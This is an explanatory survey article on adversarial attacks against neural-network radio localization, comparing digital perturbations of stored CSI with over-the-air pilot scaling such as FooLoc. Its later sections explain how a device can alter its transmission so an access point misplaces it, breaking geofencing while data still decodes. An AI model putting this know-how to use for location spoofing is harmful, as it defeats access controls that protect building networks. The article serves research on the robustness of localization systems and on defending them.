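# Adversarial examples against radio-based localization: what targeted and untargeted attacks mean

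## How a radio signal becomes a position, and what an adversarial example is for images

Radio-based localization uses radio measurements to work out where a device or a person is. Satellite positioning needs a clear view of the sky, so indoors many systems rely on the Wi-Fi or cellular equipment that a building already has. The more recent of these systems use a neural network to turn the measurements into a position. A small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a wrong answer, and researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. They first described adversarial examples for images, and the term's meaning for radio is less settled.

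An office Wi-Fi access point, the fixed unit through which devices join the network, might serve only devices inside the building, using a neural network to estimate each device's position from the signal it sends. Someone in the car park could alter their laptop's signal so that the neural network places the laptop at a desk on the ground floor, and the access point would let it connect. *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case, which it calls breaking geofencing, as one reason to study such attacks. Altering the signal can also protect a device's owner. *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems* (Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues, 2022) starts from phone users who never agreed to let a network operator track them. Any wrong position is enough for such a user, whereas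 the intruder needs a particular one.

### What the receiver measures

A radio wave changes on its way from transmitter to receiver. It loses strength, and it arrives with its phase (the point it has reached in its cycle) shifted. The receiver has to undo both changes before it can read any data, so it keeps measuring them:

1. The transmitter sends a pilot $s$, a symbol that the receiver already knows. In Wi-Fi the pilots make up the "long training field".
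2. The receiver picks up $y = hs + n$. The complex number $h$ describes what the path did to the wave, and $n$ is noise.
3. The receiver divides by the known symbol and gets the estimate $\hat{h} = y/s = h + n/s$.

The size of $\hat{h}$ gives the change in amplitude, and its angle gives the change in phase. Suppose $s = 1$ and the receiver picks up $y = 0.5j$. Noise aside, the path halved the wave's amplitude and shifted its phase by a quarter of a cycle. Dividing $y$ by $s$ gives the true channel only if the transmitter sent $s$, so a device that scales its pilot also scales the estimate.

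A Wi-Fi or cellular signal occupies many narrow frequency bands at once, called subcarriers, and the receiver repeats the division for every subcarrier in use at every antenna. With $N$ antennas and $K$ subcarriers, this gives an $N \times K$ table of complex numbers called the channel state information, or CSI. These tables vary widely in size. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *CSI-based Fingerprinting for Indoor Localization*, read 30 subcarriers at each of three antennas from an ordinary Wi-Fi card, or 90 values in all. The outdoor cellular data that Huang and colleagues used came from 64 antennas and 924 subcarriers, or 59,136 values.

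Older systems used received signal strength (RSS), a single number for how strongly the signal arrives. RSS is easy to obtain, but it hides the differences between subcarriers and fluctuates more than CSI amplitude. Wang and colleagues recorded 50 packets at each of 150 locations and found that 90% of the standard deviations for CSI amplitudes were below a tenth of the average value, compared with 60% for RSS.

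### Why CSI depends on place

The wave reaches the receiver by several routes. One may run straight, while others bounce off walls, floors and furniture. (Diffraction around obstacles and refraction through materials also play a part, as Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*.) Xiao and colleagues write the channel on subcarrier $k$, at frequency $f_k$, as a sum over these paths:

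$$h_k = \alpha_0 e^{j2\pi \tau_0 f_k} + \sum_{l \geq 1} \alpha_l e^{j2\pi \tau_l f_k} + n_k$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\tau_0$ are the attenuation and delay of the direct path, and $\alpha_l$ and $\tau_l$ are those of the $l$-th reflected path. One can picture each term as an arrow whose angle depends on delay times frequency. The copies of the wave reinforce one another where their arrows point the same way and cancel where they point in opposite directions.

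At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a 3 cm change in the difference between two path lengths turns reinforcement into cancellation. If a reflected path is 15 m longer than the direct one, its signal arrives 50 nanoseconds later. Across a 20 MHz band, the angle between the two arrows then makes one full turn, so the received strength rises and falls once over the subcarriers. Moving the device changes the path lengths and therefore the whole pattern.

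The pattern is a good but imperfect clue to position. Because people and furniture move, *Robust Sub-meter Level Indoor Localization with a Single WiFi Access Point* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each location as the source of a set of channel tables. Two separate spots can also produce similar CSI, as *CSI-Based Multi-Antenna and Multi-Point Indoor Positioning Using Probability Fusion* (Gönültaş, Lei and colleagues, 2020) points out. The hardware also introduces errors through small timing offsets and amplifier settings that are unknown at the receiver.

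Most systems therefore process the CSI before passing it to the network. The networks that Xiao and colleagues attacked take only amplitudes, because measured phases are too erratic. Gönültaş and colleagues keep some phase information. They multiply the CSI with shifted copies of itself and sum the products (an autocorrelation), which cancels any delay or phase error common to all the values. They then scale the result to unit length, which discards the overall power. An attacker's change to the signal can affect the network only if it survives this processing.

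### From CSI to a position

Fingerprinting estimates a position from CSI without a geometric model of the room. In the offline phase, someone surveys the area by placing a transmitter at known spots, recording measurements at each, and storing them with the coordinates. In the online phase, the system compares a new measurement with the stored ones and returns the position of the closest match, or an average of several close ones. A neural network replaces the stored table with a learned function. *FedWiLoc* (2025) attributes the move towards CSI and deep networks to the limits of signal-strength models and the work of keeping fingerprints up to date. Such a network can be trained on a small survey. Xiao and colleagues used 250 measurements from each of 40 spots, 1.5 m apart, in a 12 by 18 m meeting room.

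Some networks treat each surveyed spot as a class and output a probability for each one. Choosing the most probable spot gives a label, as in image recognition, but the estimate can then never fall between two spots. Designers often average the spots' coordinates instead, weighting each spot by its probability. If a spot 2 m along a corridor has probability 0.75 and a spot at 6 m has probability 0.25, the estimate is 3 m.

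Other networks output coordinates directly. *Reliable Deep Learning based Localization with CSI Fingerprints and Multiple Base Stations* (2021) describes a standard way to train them, by minimising the mean squared error between true and estimated coordinates. Xiang and colleagues favour direct coordinates, arguing that a finite set of spots, and simple combinations of them, restrict the possible answers. Their network reached a median error of 0.97 m with a single access point in an 8 by 6 m room. Both networks that Xiao and colleagues attacked also output coordinates directly. The last layer has two outputs, and a sigmoid function limits each to between 0 and 1, so the estimate cannot fall outside the rectangle that these ranges define.

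Gönültaş and colleagues use a probability map. They lay a grid of $K$ points $\mathbf{g}_k$ over the area, the network outputs a probability $p_k$ for each point, and the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{g}_k\, p_k$$

This method also takes a weighted average, but the grid points need not be surveyed spots and the training labels are different. Gönültaş and colleagues spread each label's probability over nearby points so that the average matches the true position, whereas a plain classifier's labels put all the probability on the nearest point. A network trained on the spread-out labels located devices more accurately than the same network trained on the squared error of its coordinates. This result is consistent with Xiang and colleagues' complaint about the precision lost by using a finite set of spots, because the spread-out labels largely remove that loss.

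Unlike a pair of coordinates, a map can also show that a position is ambiguous. If two spots give similar CSI, the map can have two peaks, and the map from a second access point may show which one is right. Averaging a map with two peaks gives a point between them, where the device probably is not. The average always falls within the area the grid spans, and Huang and colleagues note that this limits the error any attack can cause.

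### Adversarial examples in image recognition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for deep networks. Let $f$ be a network that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an image $x$, where $x$ is a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. For a chosen label $l$ other than $f(x)$, they look for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

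$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only keeps the result a valid image. For every network and sample they studied, they found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify the image. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labeled all the photographs they altered for it "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. Random noise does far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

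Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set a limit on the size of the change instead of looking for the smallest one. The altered input is $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, so no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. They base the limit on the sensor's precision. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. In their best-known example $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion to real numbers.

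They also explain why such tiny changes add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$ (earlier, $m$ was the number of pixels). An attacker who sets $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ although no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. If the argument carries over to radio, an attacker has much less to add up in a table of 90 CSI values than in a photograph. The argument is about linear models, though, so it is only a rough guide to any particular localization network.

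The symbol $\|\cdot\|$ stands for a norm, a measure of size, and the choice of norm decides what counts as small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual three. The $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Write $C(x)$ for the label that the network assigns and $C^*(x)$ for the correct one. Under a budget $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$ the two kinds of attack are then

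$$\text{targeted:} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad t \neq C^*(x)$$
$$\text{untargeted:} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq C^*(x)$$

Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks strictly weaker than targeted ones, because every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so they report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

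To find $\delta$, attackers usually follow the gradient of the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, one such step drove a simple digit classifier to an error rate of 99.9%. The targeted version instead lowers the loss for a target label $t$: $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms.

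Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each, pulls the result back into the set $S$ of permitted changes:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^i, y))\right)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and repeatedly reached nearly the same loss. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better.

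A white-box attacker computes these gradients directly, which requires knowing the network's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't know them but can often train a substitute network and attack that, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of theirs also fooled networks with other architectures or other training data. In radio, a white-box attacker needs to know more. Huang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the network, the processing step in front of it and the CSI that the receiver measured. Their less informed attackers use a network trained for another receiver, draw from a pool of perturbations prepared in advance, or send random ones.

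### What the image definition assumes

Four assumptions come with this definition, and for a stored photograph all of them are harmless.

The attacker can change every pixel separately, so the perturbation $\delta$ has as many free entries as $x$, and the gradient methods use all of them. Someone who can edit a stored CSI table can also change each entry separately, but a device that controls only what it transmits cannot, because the receiver computes the table.

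In an image attack, the attacker has the exact input $x$, computes the gradient at $x$, and adds $\delta$ to that same $x$. A radio receiver makes a new measurement with new noise each time, and the attacker may never see that measurement.

For images, the test of whether $x$ and $x'$ are alike is whether they look alike to a person. Mądry and colleagues choose the set $S$ to capture perceptual similarity between images, and Carlini and Wagner use the three norms to approximate it while conceding that none is a perfect measure. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with two pictures that look identical to a person. People don't judge CSI tables by eye, so a bound on the norm of a change to one needs some other justification.

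Finally, an image classifier outputs a label, which either is $t$ or isn't, whereas a localization network outputs coordinates, which are almost never exactly right. On the outdoor data of Huang and colleagues, the network's median error was about 4 m and its mean error about 23 m without any attack. Taken literally, the untargeted condition $C(x+\delta) \neq C^*(x)$ would hold for practically every measurement even with $\delta = 0$, so a definition for positions has to specify how far off an answer must be to count as wrong.

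## First view: a small change to the model's input

The simplest definition of an adversarial example for radio is the one used for images, with a table of measurements in place of the photograph. The attacker adds a bounded $\delta$ to the CSI or RSS that a receiver has already stored. The definition does not involve transmitters, antennas or walls. Such an attack is called digital, and the early tests of localization networks used attacks of this type.

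This view makes it easier to compare how hard two localization networks are to fool. The result of an attack through the air depends on where the attacker stands, what equipment they have and how the receiver sets its amplifier, so two research groups could easily get different answers for the same pair of networks. With stored data, anyone who has the dataset can test both networks on the same measurements with the same budget. Existing gradient methods also run unchanged, because a network that reads a 30 by 30 by 3 block of CSI is the same kind of function as one that reads a small color image. Years of work on images show how strong each method is.

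The attacker is also about as powerful as possible, with the same exact knowledge and freedom to change values as someone editing a photograph. Any change a radio attacker makes to the measurements can also be written as some $\delta$. If a trick at the transmitter multiplies a CSI value $x$ by $\alpha$, then adding $\delta = (\alpha - 1)x$ has the same effect, as Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*. Halving a value of 0.8 is the same as adding −0.4. A network that withstands every $\delta$ up to a given size therefore withstands every physical attack that changes its input by no more than that. Withstanding a few particular attacks is weaker evidence. Changing the stored table also avoids a practical problem. A receiver adjusts its gain and synchronizes itself in ways that gradient methods can't handle, so Gopalakrishnan and Hailes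 consider the worst possible radio signal mathematically intractable to compute.

### From recognizing signals to locating devices

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, applied the image definition to a network that recognizes modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes data in a wave. Each input was a list of 256 numbers describing a short stretch of signal, and the network chose among 11 modulations. Their untargeted attack is built from targeted ones. For each possible label, it finds the direction that most quickly lowers the loss for that label, then searches by repeated halving for the smallest step in that direction that makes the network misclassify the signal. It then uses the smallest of these steps.

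They measured the perturbation by its power. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares it with the signal and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) with the background noise. In decibels the two differ by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR}$$

At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB has the same power as the noise. At that PSR, the attack made the network misclassify every signal at all three plotted SNRs.

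This first attack assumes the attacker knows the exact input and the network, and can line the perturbation up with the signal sample by sample. Sadeghi and Larsson then relaxed all three assumptions. They computed the attack direction for a sample of inputs, stacked these directions into a matrix, and took its first principal component, the single direction that captures most of their variation. The resulting universal perturbation halved the network's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB and reduced accuracy far more than random noise of equal power. It worked almost as well when they built it on a different network and shifted it in time. They conjectured that other neural networks in the physical layer, the part of a wireless system that handles the raw signal, may have the same weakness.

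The earlier work did not model the channel. It describes an attacker who transmits, but the perturbation reaches the network exactly as designed. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) conclude that this implicitly gives the attacker access to the receiver's own signal processing. They call such attacks "direct access".

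In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Floor Classification and Indoor Localization*, Patil, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the method to positions. They used public Wi-Fi signal strength data that more than 20 people had recorded with 25 devices in three buildings with 13 floors in total. Each record lists the signal strength of 520 access points. One network predicted the floor and another predicted longitude and latitude. The attacker maximized the loss each network was trained on, which was cross-entropy for the floor and mean squared error for the position. They ran the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and the momentum iterative method, a variant that carries part of each step's gradient into the next.

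With the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 0.02$, floor accuracy on the test records fell from 0.81 to 0.059, which is worse than guessing among 13 floors. The mean position error rose from 11.83 m to 170.41 m, and the two iterative methods raised it above 200 m. Patil and colleagues normalized the signal strengths but do not give the formula. If they mapped the usable range of −104 to 0 dBm onto 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about 2 dB per access point. That is small, but the attack can apply it to every entry with a nonzero gradient, including entries for access points that the phone doesn't detect.

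Boora, Wang and Mao (2022) extended the same approach to cellular systems in *Robust Massive MIMO Localization Using Neural ODE in Adversarial Environments*. "Massive MIMO" means a base station with a large array of antennas, here 32 indoors and 64 outdoors. They converted simulated CSI into 32 by 32 images of the angle and delay at which the signal arrives. In their opening example, a perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.01$ raised the error of a convolutional network from 0.07 m to 3.97 m. In the indoor tests under projected gradient descent, the convolutional network's error reached 22.45 m, compared with 8.47 m for a second design with a layer that solves a differential equation.

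Those indoor tests used a 10 by 11 m conference room with its hallways. An error of 22 m is longer than the room's diagonal. Such errors are possible because the last layer is an ordinary linear one that doesn't keep its output inside the building, and Patil and colleagues' position network ends the same way. These very large errors are therefore partly due to the choice of output layer. In a single room, computing the position as an average of known spots would rule them out.

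### AdvLoc

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of this kind. Its system, AdvLoc, estimates a position by averaging known spots, weighted by probabilities from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers that treats each surveyed spot as a class. Two laptops served as access point and mobile device, with an Intel 5300 wireless card that reports 30 subcarriers at each of three antennas. AdvLoc turns these readings into a 30 × 30 × 3 tensor (a block of numbers). Two of the tensor's slices hold angles of arrival estimated from the phase differences between antennas, and the third holds amplitudes.

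The survey covered two places, with training spots 1.8 m apart in both. One was a corridor in an 8 by 24 m test area, where the direct path dominates. The other was a computer laboratory where desks, chairs and computer cases block most direct paths.

Three of the six attacks were those that Patil and colleagues had used. The others work differently:

- DeepFool treats the network as linear near the input and steps to the nearest boundary between classes. For a linear two-class model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is $\eta^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$. For a real network the attack repeats the step until the label changes.
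- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the wrong class has won by a set margin.
- The spatial transformation method adds nothing. It rotates and shifts the tensor as if it were a picture.

The last of these, rotation, shows how literally AdvLoc takes the comparison with images. A rotated photograph is a natural input because a camera can easily be tilted. But rotating a CSI tensor mixes values from different positions in the table, and it is hard to think of anything in a radio channel that would do this.

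Wang and colleagues tested the network in two ways. They took new measurements at the training spots and counted how often the network classified the spot correctly. They also took measurements at positions outside the training data and computed the error in meters.

At the training spots, accuracy fell as $\epsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 1. In the laboratory the clean figure was about 0.9, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the fast gradient sign method had brought it down to about 0.36. In the corridor the same attack left it at 0.65. The two iterative methods did more damage in both places. DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the spatial method took accuracy to 0.13 or lower in the corridor and below 0.065 in the laboratory. A plain network with three convolutional layers was much more fragile, falling from perfect accuracy in the corridor to zero at $\epsilon = 0.3$. (To the eye, the altered tensors look unchanged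 below about 0.4.)

The errors in meters are less dramatic. In the laboratory, the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 1$ raised the error at the training spots from 0.47 m to 2.08 m. At unseen positions, the ones a user would care about, it raised the error from 2.28 m to 2.61 m, about 15%. In the corridor, the same attack raised the average error at unseen positions from 1.36 m to 1.52 m, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner raised it above 2 m. When the attacker didn't know the network and worked from a substitute, ResNet-50, the error at unseen positions in the laboratory grew by at most about 0.25 m.

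Accuracy can collapse while the estimated position barely moves, because the estimate is an average of the surveyed spots weighted by their probabilities. If two spots are 1.8 m apart and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate lies 0.72 m from the first spot. An attack that swaps the probabilities makes the label wrong but moves the estimate only 0.36 m. Unseen positions also start from a poor baseline, since their error without an attack is 2.28 m, already larger than the spacing of the survey. Wang and colleagues attribute the corridor's resistance to its weak reflections, which make the signals from different spots easier to tell apart.

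All six attacks are designed to change the label, not to move the estimate as many meters as possible. An attacker who maximized distance might cause considerably larger errors, so AdvLoc's small errors are not good evidence that its averaging protects it. Patil and colleagues did design their attack to increase the squared error of the coordinates.

### Where the attacker would have to be

An attack that adds numbers to a CSI tensor needs someone in a position to add them. Wang and colleagues consider three places: the transmitter, the channel and the receiver. In AdvLoc the access point transmits, and the user's phone or laptop receives the signal and measures the CSI. They think the access point is a difficult target because it belongs to the building's infrastructure, which usually has better security. The open air is more accessible, but there the attacker must allow for what the channel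 does to the perturbation. That leaves the user's device, which an attacker can break into by phishing or malware. A perturbation that enters while the device is building the tensor never crosses the channel at all, so it reaches the network intact. (Their paper goes on to a defense, which is to train the network on altered tensors.)

The argument depends on whether the device or the network does the positioning. In the office network described earlier, the receiver is the access point, which Wang and colleagues call well secured. So when the network locates the device, AdvLoc's own reasoning counts against attacking at the receiver. Xiao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both study this arrangement, in which the attacker's device controls only what it sends.

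Even where the phone locates itself, malware that can rewrite the CSI on the phone can presumably also rewrite the position that the phone reports. That would be easier, since it needs no gradients or knowledge of the network, and the attacker could choose any position. Wang and colleagues don't address this objection in their case for the receiver.

Flowers and colleagues, writing about modulation, come closest in the literature to making this objection. They call direct-access attacks less realistic because these assume a compromised signal-processing chain, but they also give the best reply, that such attacks are still very useful for finding a classifier's worst-case weaknesses. On this reading, the malware doesn't have to be plausible. It is assumed only to give the attacker full access to the input, so that the result depends on the network alone. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes combine the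 two positions. They name malware and hardware Trojans as real routes into the device, alongside malicious radio signals, and model all of these as a change made after CSI extraction, which they describe as an upper bound on the disruption.

If a phone sends its CSI to a server that computes the position and unlocks a door, malware on the phone, or the phone's owner, could alter the measurements but not the computed position. However, that attacker could just as well submit a genuine CSI table recorded beside the door. The perturbation would have to be small only if the server had something to compare the table with. So the objection is right about what an intruder would do in a digital attack, but the worst-case reply still holds.

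### Models and attacks tested since

The AdvLoc and Patil results are several years old, and both the networks and the attacks have changed since. Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha (2024), in *SENTINEL*, still used the fast gradient sign method, to imitate rogue access points along a 55 m indoor path with up to 203 visible access points. Average errors grew by a factor of 5.71 for a deep network, 3.33 for a nearest-neighbor method and 3.0 for a Gaussian process, a statistical model with no neural network. They criticize AdvLoc for relying on simulated attacks, and supplemented their own simulations with signal strengths collected in the presence of real rogue access points. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Wireless Localization*, compared attacks and defenses across several positioning systems. Xuyu Wang and Shiwen Mao co-wrote that chapter and the AdvLoc,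 Patil and Boora papers, so much of the evidence for this view comes from one circle of researchers.

Some attacks described as adversarial only change the input at random. *Adversarial-Ensemble Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Enhancing Indoor Wi-Fi Positioning* (Goswami, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) represents spoofing by adding random Gaussian noise to signal strengths, and signal manipulation by scaling them at random. The undefended model's error rose only from 1.9 m to 2.3 m as the noise grew. Because the noise wasn't chosen to mislead the network, the experiment measures tolerance of random noise, which in images is much easier to withstand than an adversarial perturbation.

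The strongest recent tests come from Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, although their networks recognize activities and identify people from CSI and do not output positions. They ran five architectures on four public datasets, using a version of projected gradient descent that halves its own step size when progress stalls, with 100 steps and five random restarts. They also set the budget relative to each signal:

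$$\|\delta\|_2 \leq 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}\,\|x\|_2$$

Here the noise in the SNR is the perturbation, so 40 dB allows a change of 1% of the signal's norm, 20 dB allows 10% and 5 dB allows 56%. This fixes a weakness in the earlier work, where $\epsilon$ depends on how each group scaled its inputs, so Patil and colleagues' 0.02 and AdvLoc's 1 can't be compared directly.

For activity recognition, the average attack success rate on one dataset rose from 3.0% at 40 dB to 34.5% at 20 dB and 64.8% at 5 dB. Attacks on identification succeeded far less often, at 0.4%, 1.0% and 17.6% on the matching dataset. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently more resistant. However, they used untargeted attacks on activity recognition and targeted attacks, which are harder, on identification, so their results can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the attacker's goal.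 Attacks built on one network and tried on another succeeded much less often, at 14.5% and 22.1% at 5 dB on the two activity datasets. A single universal perturbation at 10 dB still succeeded about 45% of the time on both.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also disagree with AdvLoc about which networks are most robust. Wang and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with their three-layer network and inferred that depth and complexity bring robustness. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that a plain multilayer perceptron was the most robust on average, while ResNet-18 was among the most vulnerable for activity recognition. They summarize this as an advantage for simple architectures over high-capacity ones, but their perceptron is simple only in structure. It has between 11 and 96 million parameters, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

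## Second view: a change the device makes to its own transmission

The laptop in the car park controls only the signal that leaves its antenna. On the second view, an adversarial example is a table that the receiver measures after the device has altered its transmission. A digital attack can produce many tables that no altered transmission could.

Two groups have developed this view for localization networks, both for a device with a single transmit antenna. Xiao and colleagues' system, FooLoc, scales the Wi-Fi pilots separately on each subcarrier. Huang and colleagues pass the whole signal through a short filter.

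### Scaling the pilots

FooLoc multiplies the pilot $s_k$ on subcarrier $k$ by a number $\gamma_k$ before sending it. The receiver still divides by the $s_k$ that it expects, so the extra factor stays in its estimate. If $h_{n,k}$ is the true channel to the receiver's antenna $n$, the estimate there, noise aside, is

$$\hat{h}_{n,k} = \gamma_k h_{n,k}$$

The size of the change depends on the value it acts on, which Xiao and colleagues call the multiplicative property. A factor of 1.1 changes a CSI value of 1.0 by 0.1, but a value of 0.2 by only 0.02.

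They call a second feature the repetitive property. The device sends each pilot once and all the receiver's antennas hear the same transmission, so $\gamma_k$ carries no index for the antenna. With $N$ antennas and $K$ subcarriers the whole table becomes

$$\hat{H} = \begin{bmatrix} \gamma_1 & \cdots & \gamma_K \\ \vdots & & \vdots \\ \gamma_1 & \cdots & \gamma_K \end{bmatrix} \odot H$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the $N$ rows of factors are identical.

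FooLoc uses positive real factors because the networks it attacks take only amplitudes as input, and $|\gamma_k h_{n,k}| = \gamma_k |h_{n,k}|$. A factor that only rotated the phase would not change that input.

Take a receiver with two antennas and three subcarriers, and let the device use the factors 1.10, 0.95 and 0.90:

| | Subcarrier 1 | Subcarrier 2 | Subcarrier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor $\gamma_k$ | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
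| Antenna 1, true amplitude | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Antenna 1, measured amplitude | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Antenna 2, true amplitude | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Antenna 2, measured amplitude | 0.66 | 0.855 | 0.63 |

On subcarrier 1, the value at antenna 1 is 1.67 times the value at antenna 2, both before and after the attack. No choice of $\gamma_1$ changes that ratio, and the same holds on the other subcarriers. Raising antenna 1's value to 1.05 while leaving antenna 2's at 0.6 would require two different factors on the same subcarrier.

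### What the attacker gives up

In this example, someone editing the stored table can choose six numbers, and the device can choose three. In FooLoc's meeting-room tests, the receiver had two antennas and 56 subcarriers, so a digital attacker could have chosen 112 values independently, while the device could choose 56. The corridor tests used 52 subcarriers, so the corresponding numbers were 104 and 52. Someone attacking an image with as many pixels as the table has entries could choose as many values as the digital attacker.

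It is the repetition that costs the attacker these values. With a single receive antenna, a device that knows the channel can imitate any additive change $\delta_k$ by setting $\gamma_k = 1 + \delta_k/h_k$, provided $h_k$ is not zero. Xiao and colleagues put more weight on multiplication, and write that image methods such as the fast gradient sign method don't apply to it. The gradient carries over without trouble, though, and FooLoc's own optimization follows it. If $x_{n,k}$ is the true amplitude and $g_{n,k}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered one, the chain rule gives

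$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \gamma_k} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{n,k}\, g_{n,k}$$

The attacker loses strength in the sum over antennas because the products of amplitude and gradient can cancel. On subcarrier 2 of the example, the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.9. If the gradients were 0.9 and −0.8, the two products would sum to zero and a small change to $\gamma_2$ would do nothing. A digital attacker could still gain from both antennas by raising one value and lowering the other.

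A linear model, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain why small changes add up, gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose every factor differs from 1 by at most $\epsilon$. An attacker who can scale each antenna separately can shift the model's output by up to $\epsilon \sum_k \sum_n |x_{n,k} w_{n,k}|$, where the $w_{n,k}$ are the model's weights. The device can shift it by at most $\epsilon \sum_k \left|\sum_n x_{n,k} w_{n,k}\right|$. If the products behave like independent random numbers centered on zero, the device's shift is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 1.4 for two antennas and 8 for 64. Real networks aren't linear and neighboring antennas aren't independent, so these figures only suggest that a receiver with many antennas should be harder to fool.

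The device cannot change some features at all. Multiplying the values at two receive antennas by the same factor, even a complex one, doesn't change the phase difference between them. Two of the three slices in AdvLoc's input hold angles computed from such differences, so a single-antenna transmitter could alter only the third. Stephan, Euchner and ten Brink showed in *CSI Obfuscation* (2025) that a receiver with enough antennas can also cancel the factor because all its antennas share it.

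Although FooLoc could freely choose only half as many values as a digital attacker, it still succeeded in about 70% of targeted attacks and more than 90% of untargeted ones.

### Why the message still decodes

The receiver needs its CSI to decode the data, so a false estimate ought to spoil the message. FooLoc avoids this by scaling the payload with the same factors as the pilots. If the device wants to send the symbol $u_k$, it sends $\gamma_k u_k$. That symbol crosses the same channel as the pilot, and the receiver divides the result by its false estimate:

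$$\frac{(\gamma_k h_{n,k})\,u_k}{\gamma_k h_{n,k}} = u_k$$

The error in the channel estimate cancels the error in the payload, so the intruder's laptop can exchange data normally with the access point while the access point computes the wrong location for it.

If the device scaled only the pilots, the receiver would misread some of the data. Wi-Fi's 256-QAM, a modulation that carries eight bits per symbol, uses amplitude levels that can be written as the odd numbers from −15 to 15. Suppose the device scales a pilot by 0.9 and sends the level 13 unscaled. The receiver computes 13/0.9, or about 14.4, and reads it as 15. *Pilot Distortion Design for ToA Obfuscation in Uplink OFDM Communication* (Ercan, Pourafzal and colleagues, 2025) does alter only the pilots, to blur the receiver's estimate of the signal's arrival time. Its method has to accept this mismatch, so it limits how far the altered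 pilots may depart from the ones that are best for communication. In the paper's simulations, the loss of capacity was marginal.

The cancellation is exact only without noise. With noise $w$ at the receiver, the decoded symbol is $u_k + w/(\gamma_k h_{n,k})$, so a factor of 0.9 makes the noise 11% larger relative to the symbol, a loss of about 0.9 dB. FooLoc keeps its factors within 15% of 1, which caps the loss on any subcarrier at 1.4 dB. Xiao and colleagues say decoding is unaffected, which is slightly too strong. Their experiments measured positions, not packet delivery.

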